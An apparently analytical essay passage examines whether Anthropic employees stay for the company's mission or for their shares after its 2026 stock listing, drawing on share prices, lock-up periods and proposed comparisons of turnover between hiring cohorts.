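The third quarter of 2026 offered a better test of whether people stay for the company's success or for their shares. Zvi describes it as a rough patch in which users disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Meanwhile, the shares were rising from $58.90 in early summer to $83 at the listing. More people should have left that quarter if they stay for the company's success, and fewer if they stay for the shares. The hiring ratio Nolan reports for Anthropic covers only 2025, so it can't show which happened.

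Anthropic may also hire people who would have stayed at any company. Asher Bantock, SignalFire's head of research, suggested to Business Insider that Anthropic's senior staff were already less inclined to change jobs. The company's culture interviews could also select for such people, and Amodei told investors that it turned down very talented people who didn't fit. Researchers could test this explanation against career histories, since such people should have stayed unusually long with their previous employers.

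### Since the listing

Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the question on the morning Anthropic's shares began trading. Staff could afford to leave. Hill estimated that about 5,100 of the 5,300 employees held shares worth more than $1 million and about 2,800 held more than $10 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, though much of this paper wealth was still unvested or locked up.

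The events of the first weeks do not distinguish between the explanations. The shares fell below the listing price within a week but soon recovered. Few people would resign over a fall that lasted several days, and most would need longer than that to arrange another job.

A more serious fall is quite likely. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study by the financial firm Truist of 32 of the biggest listings ever, in which more than half of the companies' shares fell by at least 50% at some point in the first year. At half its listing price, an Anthropic share would be worth $41.50. Shares granted at the early-summer price would then have lost 30% of their value, but $41.50 is still about 32 times the average exercise price of options from 2024.

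This difference allows a useful comparison, because both groups would be working for the same company with the same mission and models. Recent recruits should leave at much higher rates than earlier ones if shares keep people there, and at more similar rates if the mission does. The comparison would need to account for the possibility that people who joined a small research company in 2024 cared more about safety to begin with.

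It will take longer to see how the end of the sale restrictions affects turnover. Most existing holders face limits on selling their shares for up to 180 days, or until mid-May 2027, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Some early staff will presumably leave once they have sold enough to be financially secure, whatever kept them there before. Where they go will be more informative than how many leave, because a researcher who had stayed only for the shares would have little reason to take a job at METR.
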